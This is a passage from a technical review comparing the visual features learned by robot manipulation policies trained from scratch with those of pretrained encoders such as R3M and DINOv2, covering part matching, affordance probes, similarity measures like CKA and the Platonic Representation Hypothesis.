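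All nine encoders were pretrained, so the study doesn't show how much state an encoder trained from scratch would contain. In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained encoders on MetaWorld, once with only the usual policy loss (action error) and once with state prediction added as a second loss. Adding state prediction raised the success rate for all five, from 0.671 to 0.743 for MoCo-v3 and from 0.767 to 0.795 for DINOv2. Training on action error alone had apparently left out some useful information about the scene, or left it in a form that the action head could not use well. An encoder that starts from random weights and learns only from action error would probably have larger gaps.

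### Matching the same part on different objects

A policy that has learned to grasp one mug by its handle could reuse that skill if the handles of other mugs had similar features. The usual test is to compare patches. Choose a patch on the handle in one photograph, with feature vector $f$, and compute its cosine similarity to every patch $g_j$ in another photograph:

$$\cos(f,g_j)=\frac{f\cdot g_j}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

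The patch with the highest value is the match. With DINO's features, it often lies on the same part of the second object, even when the objects belong to different categories. Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) described this behaviour in detail in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*. They got slightly cleaner matches from the keys, vectors that the attention layers compute for each patch, than from the patch tokens. They also found that shallow layers mostly encode where a patch is in the image, while deeper layers encode more of what it shows.

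In their most relevant experiment, Amir and colleagues compared DINO with a vision transformer trained to label photographs. The two networks had the same architecture and training images and differed only in supervision. The researchers extracted the features of every patch in 50 pictures of animals from five species and plotted them with t-SNE, which places vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. DINO's features grouped by body part across species, while the other network's features grouped by species regardless of body part.

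The two encoders shared an architecture and a million training photographs, but their features still grouped differently. This is about as clean a test of convergence as there is in the literature on parts, although neither encoder came from a robot policy. DINO and a policy trained from scratch differ even more in training, because they differ in images as well as loss.

DINOv2 has the same property. Oquab and colleagues used principal component analysis on its patch tokens to find the directions along which the features vary most. The first direction separated the main object from the background, and the next ones corresponded to parts of the object. These parts matched between images of the same category despite changes in pose and style.

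It is less clear what makes two parts similar in these encoders. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) compared a patch on a mug's handle with other objects that contain rings, photographed from two viewpoints. When little more than the ring shapes was visible, the handle patch matched all of them, regardless of colour or material. When the whole objects were visible, the match was much weaker for rings that did not belong to a cup. Shape and object category therefore both contribute, and their balance depends on what else is in view. Matching by shape would sometimes be useful to a robot, because a ring on a key holder can be grasped in much the same way as one on a mug.

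### Nearest patches in policies trained on actions

In *Aligning Policy Encoders with a Shape Teacher*, Bernardy, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) applied a similar patch test to diffusion policies trained on robot data. They mainly studied training policies to match another model's features, but they also tested ordinary policies as baselines. The encoder was a small vision transformer with DINOv2's design but without its weights.

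The images came from LIBERO-Object, a suite of tasks with grocery items. Bernardy and colleagues sorted ten of the items into four shapes: drink cartons, boxes, tins and bottles. For each patch with at least half its area on one of these items, they found the patch with the most similar features and recorded where it lay. They averaged the results over 1,000 images.

| Training of the policy | Same object | Object of similar shape | Unrelated region |
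|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on the test tasks | 17.8% | 10.7% | 71.5% |
| On LIBERO-90, then on the test tasks | 10.2% | 8.2% | 81.6% |

*Location of the most similar patch, from Bernardy and colleagues.*

Bernardy and colleagues call the second policy pretrained, but it was pretrained on LIBERO-90, a large set of robot tasks in the same benchmark. Both rows therefore describe encoders trained on actions, not encoders like R3M or DINOv2.

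In both policies, most patches on a milk carton or a ketchup bottle had their closest match somewhere irrelevant, such as the table or an item of another shape. This looks quite unlike the part matching in DINO, but it is hard to interpret because the results table gives no chance level. If a typical item covered 3% of the image, random matching would hit the same object about 3% of the time and 17.8% would be clear evidence of object structure, but if it covered 15%, the same result would be almost no evidence of it. Even an encoder with random weights would find some matches on the same object, because neighbouring patches often share a colour.

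The search is also described inconsistently, which adds to the uncertainty. The table's caption defines the match as the most similar patch among all the evaluated images, but the appendix describes a search within a single image. Finding the same bottle is easier within one image, where a neighboring patch may look nearly identical, so the two searches would have different chance levels.

The table also has no row for DINOv2 itself. Its ability to match parts in photographs is well documented, but it might also do poorly on simulated groceries at low resolution. Policies trained from scratch to match DINOv2's features still had 58.2% of their matches in unrelated regions, which suggests that part of the high figure may come from the test. Without DINOv2's own score on these images, the gap between the two kinds of encoder can't be measured reliably.

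The comparison between the two rows is safer, because the test was the same for both. The policy trained with additional robot data showed less object matching, even though it was far better at the tasks. After 100 passes through the training data, it succeeded in 85% of trials on LIBERO-Object, against 10% for the policy trained from scratch. If the patch test used weights from about that stage, the from-scratch row describes an encoder that could barely support the task. A policy can thus become competent without its patches matching the way DINO's do. It may need only a few features to identify and locate the item to reach for, and the rest of each patch's vector can encode the surroundings, the position in the image or nothing useful.

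Bernardy and colleagues also averaged the patches over each object and plotted the averages with t-SNE. The averages from the ordinary policy trained from scratch grouped somewhat by category, but less clearly than those from a policy trained to match a model of 3D shape. This agrees with the patch results, though a t-SNE plot does not measure the size of the difference.

### Reading affordances from pretrained features

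A mug's handle is a part, and being graspable is an affordance of that part. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment, because an encoder that distinguishes handles from the rest of a mug makes graspable regions easy to find, even if it has learned nothing about grasping.

Zhang, Li and Zhang tested several large vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, on the UMD dataset, which labels the regions of tools with seven affordances. They froze each model and trained a single linear layer to predict the affordance at each place in the image, using 11,800 training images and 14,020 test images. They scored each model by the mean Jaccard index between predicted and labelled regions.

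The models that had done best in an earlier study of 3D shape also did best at affordances. To check whether shape was the reason, Zhang and colleagues added estimates of depth and surface direction to the features given to the linear probe. This considerably helped CLIP and SigLIP, which had learned by matching images with text. It helped DINOv2 very little, presumably because its features already contained most of that information. This suggests that DINOv2 does well at affordances largely because it encodes shape and parts. The link between a blade and cutting came from the labels used to train the probe.

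Image generators seem to contain a different kind of information. Zhang and colleagues prompted Flux Kontext, a model that edits images from written instructions, to add a hand holding a knife, and recorded which image regions the model's attention linked most strongly to the verb in the instruction. These regions tended to be where contact would occur, even when the model failed to draw the hand. On AGD20K, a benchmark with maps of where people interact with objects, the attention maps had an error of 1.825 (measured by KL divergence, where lower is better). Combining them with parts from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, reduced the error to 1.493. LOCATE, a method trained on weak affordance labels, had an error of 1.405.

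The combination worked better than the verb maps alone, which suggests that neither model fully represents affordances. DINOv3 contributes sharp part boundaries, and Flux Kontext links the part to the action. Behaviour cloning would in principle also supply this link, because its training data include actions, but the study did not test a robot policy or the pretrained encoders R3M and VC-1.

### Training on affordance labels

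An older experiment used an affordance task to compare training from scratch with pretraining. Wang and Tarr (2020), in *Learning Intermediate Features of Object Affordances with a Convolutional Neural Network*, asked people what they could do with each of about 500 kinds of object in ImageNet, and used the five most common answers for each as its labels. They then trained a ResNet-18 on some 630,000 images to predict 55 of these actions, such as "ride", "wear" and "fill". One version started from random weights and another from a network trained to recognise object categories. No object category appeared in both the training and test images, so the networks could not succeed just by matching a test object to a category seen in training.

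The network trained from scratch predicted 37.47% of the test labels correctly and the fine-tuned one 44.62%, compared with 6.86% for always guessing the most frequent labels. When Wang and Tarr repeated the images of rare actions to give those actions more weight, the networks scored 53.43% and 55.42%, which narrowed the gap from about 7 percentage points to 2.

The study compared features using ten images from each of 30 object categories, measuring the distance between every pair of images in each layer. In the fourth and last stage of the network, the version trained from scratch and the fine-tuned one had similar patterns of distances despite their different starting points, and both patterns resembled the distances between the affordance labels. The original object-recognition network, which was trained on the same collection of photographs but not on affordances, did not show this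 pattern.

The comparison was by eye, from pictures of the distance matrices, with only one network of each kind. It is still relevant to robots because it separates the effect of the initial weights from that of the training objective. R3M and DINOv2 are like the off-the-shelf network, since they were trained on a different objective from the policy's. By analogy, a frozen pretrained encoder would differ from one trained from scratch, and fine-tuning it on the policy's task might bring the two closer.

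One weakness of the analogy is that affordance labels are a very different signal from robot actions. Wang and Tarr's labels apply to whole categories, so every picture of a cup has the same labels, regardless of where the handle is or whether anything could reach the cup. The network has to find what hundreds of kinds of object have in common. In behaviour cloning, the target is a movement, such as two centimetres to the left with the gripper open, and it changes from moment to moment while the cup and its affordances stay the same. The demonstrations also show only what the demonstrator chose to do. If the task is always to lift the cup, nothing in the data indicates that one can pour from it.

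### Affordances in a policy trained from scratch

A simple, direct test would be to freeze the encoder of a policy trained from scratch and train the same linear layer on UMD that Zhang and colleagues used for DINOv2. There appears to be no published result of this kind. The closest substitute is a behavioural experiment in which the robot has to grasp objects it has never seen.

In *Generalizable Imitation Learning Through Pre-Trained Representations* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2023), a simulated arm learned to lift mugs from 60 demonstrations for each of three mugs. The demonstrator always picked up the mug by its handle. The arm was then tested on a fourth mug with a different shape and appearance, and each of the four mugs was the test mug in turn. In a second experiment, the arm trained on a mug, a pan and a screwdriver and then had to lift 21 other objects, including hammers, teapots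 and shoes.

Chang and colleagues' method builds on the part matching in DINO and leaves the encoder frozen. It sorts the patch features from the demonstrations into 100 clusters and keeps the 50 that stand out most consistently. One cluster might correspond to handles and another to the tip of the gripper. In each new image, the method finds the patch whose feature is closest to the centre of each remaining cluster and gives the action head only the positions of those patches.

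| Encoder | Training mugs | Unseen mug | 21 unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO transformer, frozen, as part positions | 60.6 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 49.4 | 31.2 | 24.9 |
| VC-1, frozen | 53.9 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
| DINO ResNet-50, frozen | 44.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, frozen | 47.4 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| MVP, frozen | 37.4 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| R3M, frozen | 48.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

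*Success rates in percent with the same simple type of action head, averaged over three random seeds, from Chang and colleagues.*

R3M and the encoder trained from scratch scored about the same on the training mugs, at 48.0% and 49.4%. On the unseen mug, R3M fell to 3.2%, while the encoder trained from scratch fell only to 31.2%. The two policies must have relied on different properties of the image, since similar properties would have transferred to the new mug about equally well. R3M may still have a feature for handles. The encoder trained from scratch gave its policy keypoints from a spatial softmax, whereas VC-1 and MVP gave theirs only a summary token, and the choice of output strongly affects success. When Chang and colleagues used the DINO transformer's summary token instead of its part positions, success on unseen mugs dropped by 15 percentage points, to about the level of the policy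 trained from scratch.

The three ResNet-50s in the middle of the table make a fairer comparison, because they share an architecture and all use a spatial softmax. The encoder trained from scratch did at least twice as well on the unseen mug as either frozen encoder. Learning from at most a few hundred grasps produced features that carried over to new mugs better than features from ImageNet. But this advantage depended on the action head. With a recurrent head, which also has a memory of earlier images, the frozen DINO ResNet reached 29.3%, compared with 22.0% for the ResNet trained from scratch.

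The policy trained from scratch on the mug, pan and screwdriver lifted the spatula in 72.7% of trials, the hammer in 58.7% and the hair straightener in 55.3%. All three have a long, straight section to hold, like the screwdriver and the pan's handle. The policy lifted the teapot in only 5.3% of trials and the pitcher in 10.7%, although both have a handle on the side, like the mug. These results are more consistent with the policy having learned a feature for long, thin shapes than a general feature for places to grasp. However, the method based on DINO's parts also did badly on the teapot (14.0%) and the pitcher (8.0%), so these objects may just be hard to lift.

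## Measuring how similar two representations are

A probe tests whether an encoder's features contain one chosen quantity, such as the position of a mug. A similarity score compares the features that two encoders compute for the same images and summarizes the comparison as a single number, without requiring anyone to decide in advance what the features should represent. The common scores can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of encoders because each ignores different aspects of the features.

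### Linear CKA

Suppose two encoders process the same $n$ images. Put the first encoder's features in a matrix $X$, with one row per image and one column per feature, and the second encoder's features in a matrix $Y$, which may have a different number of columns. Then subtract each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

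$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator can also be written as a sum over pairs of images:

$$\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(XX^{\top})_{ij}\,(YY^{\top})_{ij}.$$

The entry $(XX^{\top})_{ij}$ is the dot product of the features of images $i$ and $j$, which is large when the first encoder represents the two images similarly. The sum is large when pairs of images that are similar in one encoder are also similar in the other. The denominator sets the score of two identical arrangements to 1. A score of 0 means no feature of one encoder is correlated with any feature of the other.

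The score depends only on dot products between the images' feature vectors, so rotating or reflecting all the features together doesn't change it. Two encoders that output a mug's position as $(x,y)$ and $(y,x)$ therefore score 1, although they are not interchangeable. Stretching a single feature does change the score, because features that vary more affect it more.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, also ignores stretching, along with every other invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such score can't distinguish between encoders that output at least as many numbers as there are images, because they all get the same result. The ResNet-18 without pooling that Chen, Hu and colleagues trained outputs 4,608 numbers, so a comparison using CCA would need considerably more images than that. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that stretching matters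 because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. An action head would presumably learn to use a strong feature sooner than a weak one.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested similarity measures on ten small convolutional networks that had the same architecture and training images but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) 1.4% and 10.6%.

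### Dissimilarity tables and nearest neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with models. For each encoder, it builds a table of the dissimilarity between every two images, and then correlates the two tables. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used the version

$$D_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}(x_i,x_j),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)_{i<j}$$

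where $x_i$ is the list of features for image $i$. Wang and Tarr's comparison of affordance networks was an informal version of this, since they judged the distance tables by eye. Other versions of RSA use ordinary distances between feature vectors in place of $1-\mathrm{corr}$.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less of the information. For each image $i$, find its $m$ nearest neighbours in the first encoder, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$, and average the share that they have in common:

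$$\mathrm{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{m}.$$

If the two encoders have three of every image's ten nearest neighbours in common, the score is 0.3. The score depends only on which images are among the ten nearest, not on how far away they are or on anything about more distant images. If the score is high, a simple robot controller that copies the action from the most similar demonstration frame would choose many of the same frames with either encoder.

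| Change to one encoder's features | CKA | RSA | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the features | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Multiplying all of them by one positive number | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Adding a constant to one feature | ignored | counts | ignored |
| Rotating all of them together | ignored | counts | ignored |
| Stretching one feature | counts | counts | counts if neighbours change |

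*RSA here uses the correlation formula above; with ordinary distances it ignores the same changes as CKA. Overlap here uses ordinary distances.*

### An example with four frames

Take four camera frames, in which a block is on the left or the right and the background is red or blue. Encoder A outputs one number, −1 for a block on the left and 1 for a block on the right. Encoder B outputs the same number and a second one for the background, $-k$ for red and $k$ for blue. In the order left-red, left-blue, right-red, right-blue, the features are

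$$X=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-k\\-1&k\\1&-k\\1&k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns already have a mean of zero. Multiplying out gives $Y^{\top}X=(4,0)^{\top}$ and $X^{\top}X=4$, while $Y^{\top}Y$ has $4$ and $4k^2$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{16}{4\cdot 4\sqrt{1+k^4}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^4}}.$$

| $k$ | CKA | RSA (squared distances) | Overlap ($m=1$) |
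|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | tie |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.41 | 0 |

*Similarity of encoders A and B. At $k=1$, two frames are equally close to each frame in encoder B.*

Encoder B's first output is exactly the block's position in every row of the table. A linear probe would recover it perfectly, and an action head could use it by ignoring the second output. The scores fall because the background accounts for a growing share of the variance in B's features, reaching 90% at $k=3$. A low similarity score therefore does not show that a feature is missing from one of the encoders.

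High scores can also mislead. Suppose encoder C outputs only the background colour, as −3 or 3. Its CKA with encoder B at $k=3$ is 0.99, although C contains no information about the block, so no policy could use it to find one. In robot images, the arm, the lighting or the background may easily vary more than the position of a small part, and whatever varies most will dominate the score.

The choice of images matters as much. If every frame has a red background, B's second output never changes, so B's CKA with A is 1 whatever the value of $k$. If the background were always red when the block was on the left and blue when it was on the right, encoders A and C would also score 1, even though they record different things. Demonstrations collected in one room over one afternoon could well contain such coincidences.

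### What to compare a score with

A CKA of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated encoders would score on the same images. One way to find out is to shuffle one encoder's frames, so that each image's features in $X$ are paired with a different image's features in $Y$. Any similarity that remains is due to chance.

Two unrelated encoders can have a high CKA by chance. If each outputs $d$ independent random numbers of equal variance for each of $n$ images, their expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 for 512 features and 512 images. Correlations among real features usually lower this figure, but wider encoders still tend to score higher by chance. Chance affects neighbour overlap much less. With $m$ neighbours per image, the expected overlap is $m/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 images, regardless of the encoder's width.

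Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffling into a correction that works for any score. They shuffle the images 200 times, take the level $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With $\tau=0.5$, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks because having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely. The method also corrects for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffled set.

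Neighbouring frames in a robot demonstration are almost identical. Shuffling single frames destroys this structure along with the pairing, so the chance level comes out too low. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data require shuffles that preserve the groups. It is simpler to take one frame from each demonstration. This also prevents a misleadingly high overlap, since a frame's nearest neighbour in almost any encoder is usually the frame before or after it.

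Untrained networks provide another baseline. Hermann and Lampinen found an average RSA score of 0.619 between networks with random weights, almost the same as the 0.624 between networks trained to recognise shapes. The architecture and the images alone can evidently produce a good deal of similarity.

Comparing copies of the same network trained from different random seeds indicates how high a similarity score could reasonably get. Hermann and Lampinen's texture-recognition networks scored only 0.408 with one another, although they had learned the same task from the same kind of images. If a policy trained from scratch scored 0.4 with R3M, that would be about as high as could be expected if two such policies also scored 0.4 with each other, but low if they scored 0.9.

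### When separately trained networks grow alike

Convergence should be easiest between networks that differ only in their random seed. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four such networks on ImageNet, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They paired each channel in one network with the channel in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst only about 0.3. Some features appeared in both networks, and others in only one. The match was closest in the first of the five convolutional layers and poorest in the fourth.

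Groups of channels often matched better than single channels. Two networks might both represent faces with a few channels, for example, but divide the information among them differently. Linear CKA would ignore this difference if the two sets of channels were rotations of each other. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA and found consistent similarity between networks trained from different seeds. Even networks trained on different sets of small photographs were similar, but only in their early layers. In the last hidden layer of networks trained to recognise ten categories, the part that two seeds strongly shared had only about ten dimensions out of 64. Near the output, these networks seem to have shared mostly what the task required.

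Networks trained on different tasks are a better model for the question about robots. Hermann and Lampinen trained each network to name one attribute, either shape, texture or colour, in pictures where all three varied independently. Two networks trained on different attributes were less alike than a trained network and an untrained one. Linear probes suggest that this is because different tasks moved the networks away from their common starting point in different directions. An untrained network already contained some information about all three attributes, and training strengthened the one that the task needed while partly suppressing the others.

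When two attributes both predicted the answer perfectly, the networks mainly learned the easier one. For example, when colour and shape always went together, colour was far easier to read from the trained network, and in some layers shape was harder to read than before training. A policy trained from scratch could likewise neglect shape if colour always predicted the demonstrated action. An encoder pretrained on varied photographs should be less likely to neglect it.

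Another experiment, on strings of binary digits, showed a problem similar to the one with encoders B and C. A network trained to report both an easy feature and a difficult one had an arrangement much like that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. The easy feature dominated the similarity score even though the first network also represented the difficult one.

In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) obtained results that look more favourable to convergence. They trained ResNets on computer-generated images of a single object against a random background to estimate the object's distance, position in the image, rotation or category. Distance, position and rotation are closer than category labels to what a manipulation policy needs. On 2,000 new images, CKA between networks with different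 targets was high in the early and middle layers, often at least as high as between networks trained on the same target from different seeds. The networks diverged in the last few layers, and those trained on rotation differed most from the rest.

The two studies agree better than they first appear to. Hermann and Lampinen measured only upper layers, which is where Xie, Huang and colleagues found the differences. They also trained on only about 3,400 images, while Xie, Huang and colleagues generated sets of up to 100 million. For a robot policy, the upper layers matter most because the action head usually receives the encoder's final features. Even if early layers converge on similar edge and texture filters, the features at the output could still be quite different.

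Xie, Huang and colleagues attribute part of the similarity between their networks to variety in the training images. When an object's rotation varies, a network trained only to estimate distance tends to learn something about rotation too. Robot demonstrations usually vary much less, with a fixed camera and the same few objects. If they are right, a policy trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations should learn fewer incidental features. It should therefore resemble a broadly pretrained encoder less than their networks resemble one another.

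### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by the overlap in their ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places, and counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model did well on. Models that did well on many tasks had similar neighbours, while weak models differed both from the strong ones and from one another. The sample included no robot policies and was less varied than its size suggests, because 60 of the 78 models were ResNets trained with contrastive losses, which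 pull the features of related images together and push others apart.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the possibilities. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which should make them less likely to differ needlessly.

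They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised case. A contrastive network that learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time will, with enough data and capacity, arrive at features that satisfy

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends on the events, not on the sensor that recorded them. A network trained on images and another trained on sentences about the same events would therefore have the same dot products between events, and a CKA of 1. The proof assumes that each observation identifies its event completely, which a camera image with one object hidden behind another does not. R3M's time-contrastive loss is loosely of this type. Behaviour cloning isn't, so the proof gives no reason to expect a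 policy trained only on actions to reach the same features.

The general argument doesn't fit such a policy very well either. Huh and colleagues restrict it to systems that must perform well on many tasks, and accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. They have also so far seen less convergence in robotics, which they attribute partly to slow and expensive hardware that limits the training data. A small encoder trained from scratch on one task also has little data and limited capacity. The hypothesis makes a more definite prediction for R3M, VC-1 and DINOv2, which should become more alike as they improve, and perhaps for large policies trained on many robots and tasks.

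### What remains after the 2026 re-analysis

The boldest part of the hypothesis is that it covers both vision and language models. Huh and colleagues found that better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models on a set of captioned pictures, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 before any search over layers, so the overlap is real. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

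Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using their shuffling correction. Raw CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The apparent trend had come largely from better models being wider and deeper. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after correction.

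Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between neighbours match across models. A version of CKA that gives weight only to small distances showed no similarity after correction. The models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues propose calling this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Their result doesn't overturn the similarity that Huh and colleagues reported among vision models, because their main test used pairs of vision and language models, and Huh and colleagues had measured neighbour overlap, not the distances between neighbours.

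Other critics object to the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models arrange things similarly, but argues that the Platonic reading is unjustified because the reality Huh and colleagues describe is a set of events with probabilities, not a representation that models could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that scores based on correlation cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If horses, and sometimes cows on a dark night, set off the same internal state, correlations alone don't settle whether the state stands for horses or for "horse or cow". A similar problem arises with encoders A and C when the background always changes with the block. Their perfect score can't show that one records position and the other colour, but testing them on new frames where position and colour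 vary separately would.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in simulated control, a setting closer to robotics. They trained networks to predict how a scene changes after an action, such as pushing a block or moving a rope. These predictors had the same design, but each received features from a different frozen encoder: one of several sizes of DINOv2, the image–text model SigLIP, a masked autoencoder similar to MVP, or a ResNet. The researchers measured neighbour overlap between the predictors' internal features and those of a reference predictor built on the smallest DINOv2.

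Over ten passes through the data, the predictors built on SigLIP and the masked autoencoder grew more like the reference on most tasks. Overlap usually fell at the start of training and then recovered, so their similarity did not simply come from the frozen encoders. Learning the same task can thus make later layers more alike even when the encoders below them differ. The predictor built on the ResNet remained dissimilar throughout. This could be because the other encoders were all transformers, or because the ResNet predictor was the weakest, succeeding in 26% of block-pushing trials compared with 90% for the reference. Many policies trained from scratch use ResNets, while VC-1 and DINOv2 are transformers, so comparing them would leave the same ambiguity. Because the encoders were frozen, the experiment can't show what an encoder trained on the task would have learned.

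### Comparing features with robot motion

In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) use neighbour overlap to compare a model's features with a robot's motions. From each of several thousand recorded demonstrations, they take one frame, its written instruction, and the path the robot's gripper followed next. They find each demonstration's neighbours once by the model's features and once by gripper path, comparing paths with a distance that allows for differences in speed. The score is high when demonstrations with similar features also have similar motions. The published values use a weighted form of the overlap called CKNNA, in which shared neighbours count for more if their features are more alike.

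The researchers scored 14 frozen pretrained encoders on 6,000 demonstrations from DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings. They compared the scores with success rates that Hu and colleagues published in 2023 for policies trained on the same encoders across 21 simulated tasks. With one to five demonstrations per task, behaviour cloning succeeded more often with higher-scoring encoders, with a correlation of 0.677. With the largest number of demonstrations, the correlation was 0.236. When a robot learned by trial and error from rewards based on distances between features, the correlation was 0.774.

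The correlation of 0.677 across 14 encoders has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.89. It makes sense that the correlation falls with more demonstrations, because the action head then has enough data to learn from features that are poorly arranged for the task.

The score compares an encoder's features with motion, so it doesn't directly measure how similar two encoders are. Two encoders can get the same score by matching the motion on different demonstrations, and they might have no neighbours in common. All 14 encoders were also pretrained, so the test doesn't show how one trained from scratch would score.

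Another of their experiments bears on the effect of training on actions. They compared two versions of a vision-language-action model, a large policy built on a model of images and text. The version whose vision encoder stayed frozen during robot training scored 41% lower on sensorimotor alignment than the version trained throughout, and succeeded 40% less often. Training to reduce action error apparently organized the features by motion more than pretraining had. An encoder trained from scratch would also learn from action error, but without pretrained features to start from. This is only one pair of models, though, and the alignment score can be sensitive to its settings. For five policies on real robots, its correlation with success was 0.831 when the team looked 110 steps ahead, but 0.429 at the seven steps they had specified beforehand.

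### The missing direct comparison

There appears to be no published CKA, RSA or neighbour-overlap score between a manipulation encoder trained from scratch and R3M, VC-1 or DINOv2. Researchers have used CKA to compare an encoder before and after fine-tuning, but that measures how much one network changed, not whether two separate networks learned similar features. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024) includes most of what such a comparison needs, since it evaluates end-to-end policies alongside policies built on R3M, MVP and VIP (another encoder designed for control). However, it reports how well the policies perform and what their encoders contribute, including when the encoders are swapped, rather than how similar their representations are.

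The general evidence suggests that a direct comparison would probably find fairly similar early layers, especially between networks of the same architecture. The final features would probably be less similar, because the training objectives differ and robot demonstrations contain little variety. Nobody seems to have measured how large the difference is, and it could depend heavily on the amount of robot data.

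A useful measurement would need several policies trained from scratch with different seeds, an untrained network of the same architecture, and one frame from each of many demonstrations. Ideally, the object's position would vary independently of the lighting and background, so that a shared response to lighting isn't mistaken for a shared representation of the object. A probe for the object's position would help interpret a low score. Ku and colleagues have already done much of the training. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and used a frozen R3M ResNet-50 on the same assembly task. Scoring that pair would require little more than running both networks on the same images.

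## Exchanging encoders between policies

If two encoders have learned the same features, each should work in the other's policy. A strict test swaps in the other encoder and leaves the existing action head unchanged, so it can fail even if the encoders differ only in the order of their features. A more lenient test freezes the swapped-in encoder and trains a new action head on it. The new head can adapt to such differences, so a failure here is stronger evidence that the encoders learned different features.

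### Visual Alignment Testing

*Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* applies the lenient test to encoders trained end-to-end on different tasks. The procedure, called Visual Alignment Testing, needs two tasks that show the same objects but require different actions. In one pair, mugs and a box of Spam stand on a table. Task 0 is to reach for the nearest mug and task 1 is to reach for the Spam. The test has three steps:

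1. Train one policy end-to-end on each task, which gives the encoders $f_0$ and $f_1$.
2. Freeze $f_0$ and train a new action head on it, using the demonstrations of task 1.
3. Compare this policy with the native policy for task 1, which has $f_1$ and its original head.

If an end-to-end encoder only described the scene, $f_0$ and $f_1$ would have similar features, and exchanging them would reduce performance only slightly. The researchers ran the test with a plain two-layer action head and with a diffusion head.

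| Encoder's original task | New task | Head | Exchanged encoder | Native encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut | Nut Assembly | Plain | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| | | Diffusion | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Can | Pick Place | Plain | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| | | Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Reaching for a ball (real robot) | Putting the ball in a bucket | Plain | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| | | Diffusion | 0.00 | 1.00 |

*Success rates from Feature Extractor or Decision Maker, over 150 trials per policy in simulation and 20 on the real robot.*

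The exchanged encoder did worse every time, including on the mug and the Spam, where the researchers compared prediction errors on held-out demonstrations instead of success rates. They conclude that end-to-end encoders take an active part in decision-making, and their saliency maps seem to support this.

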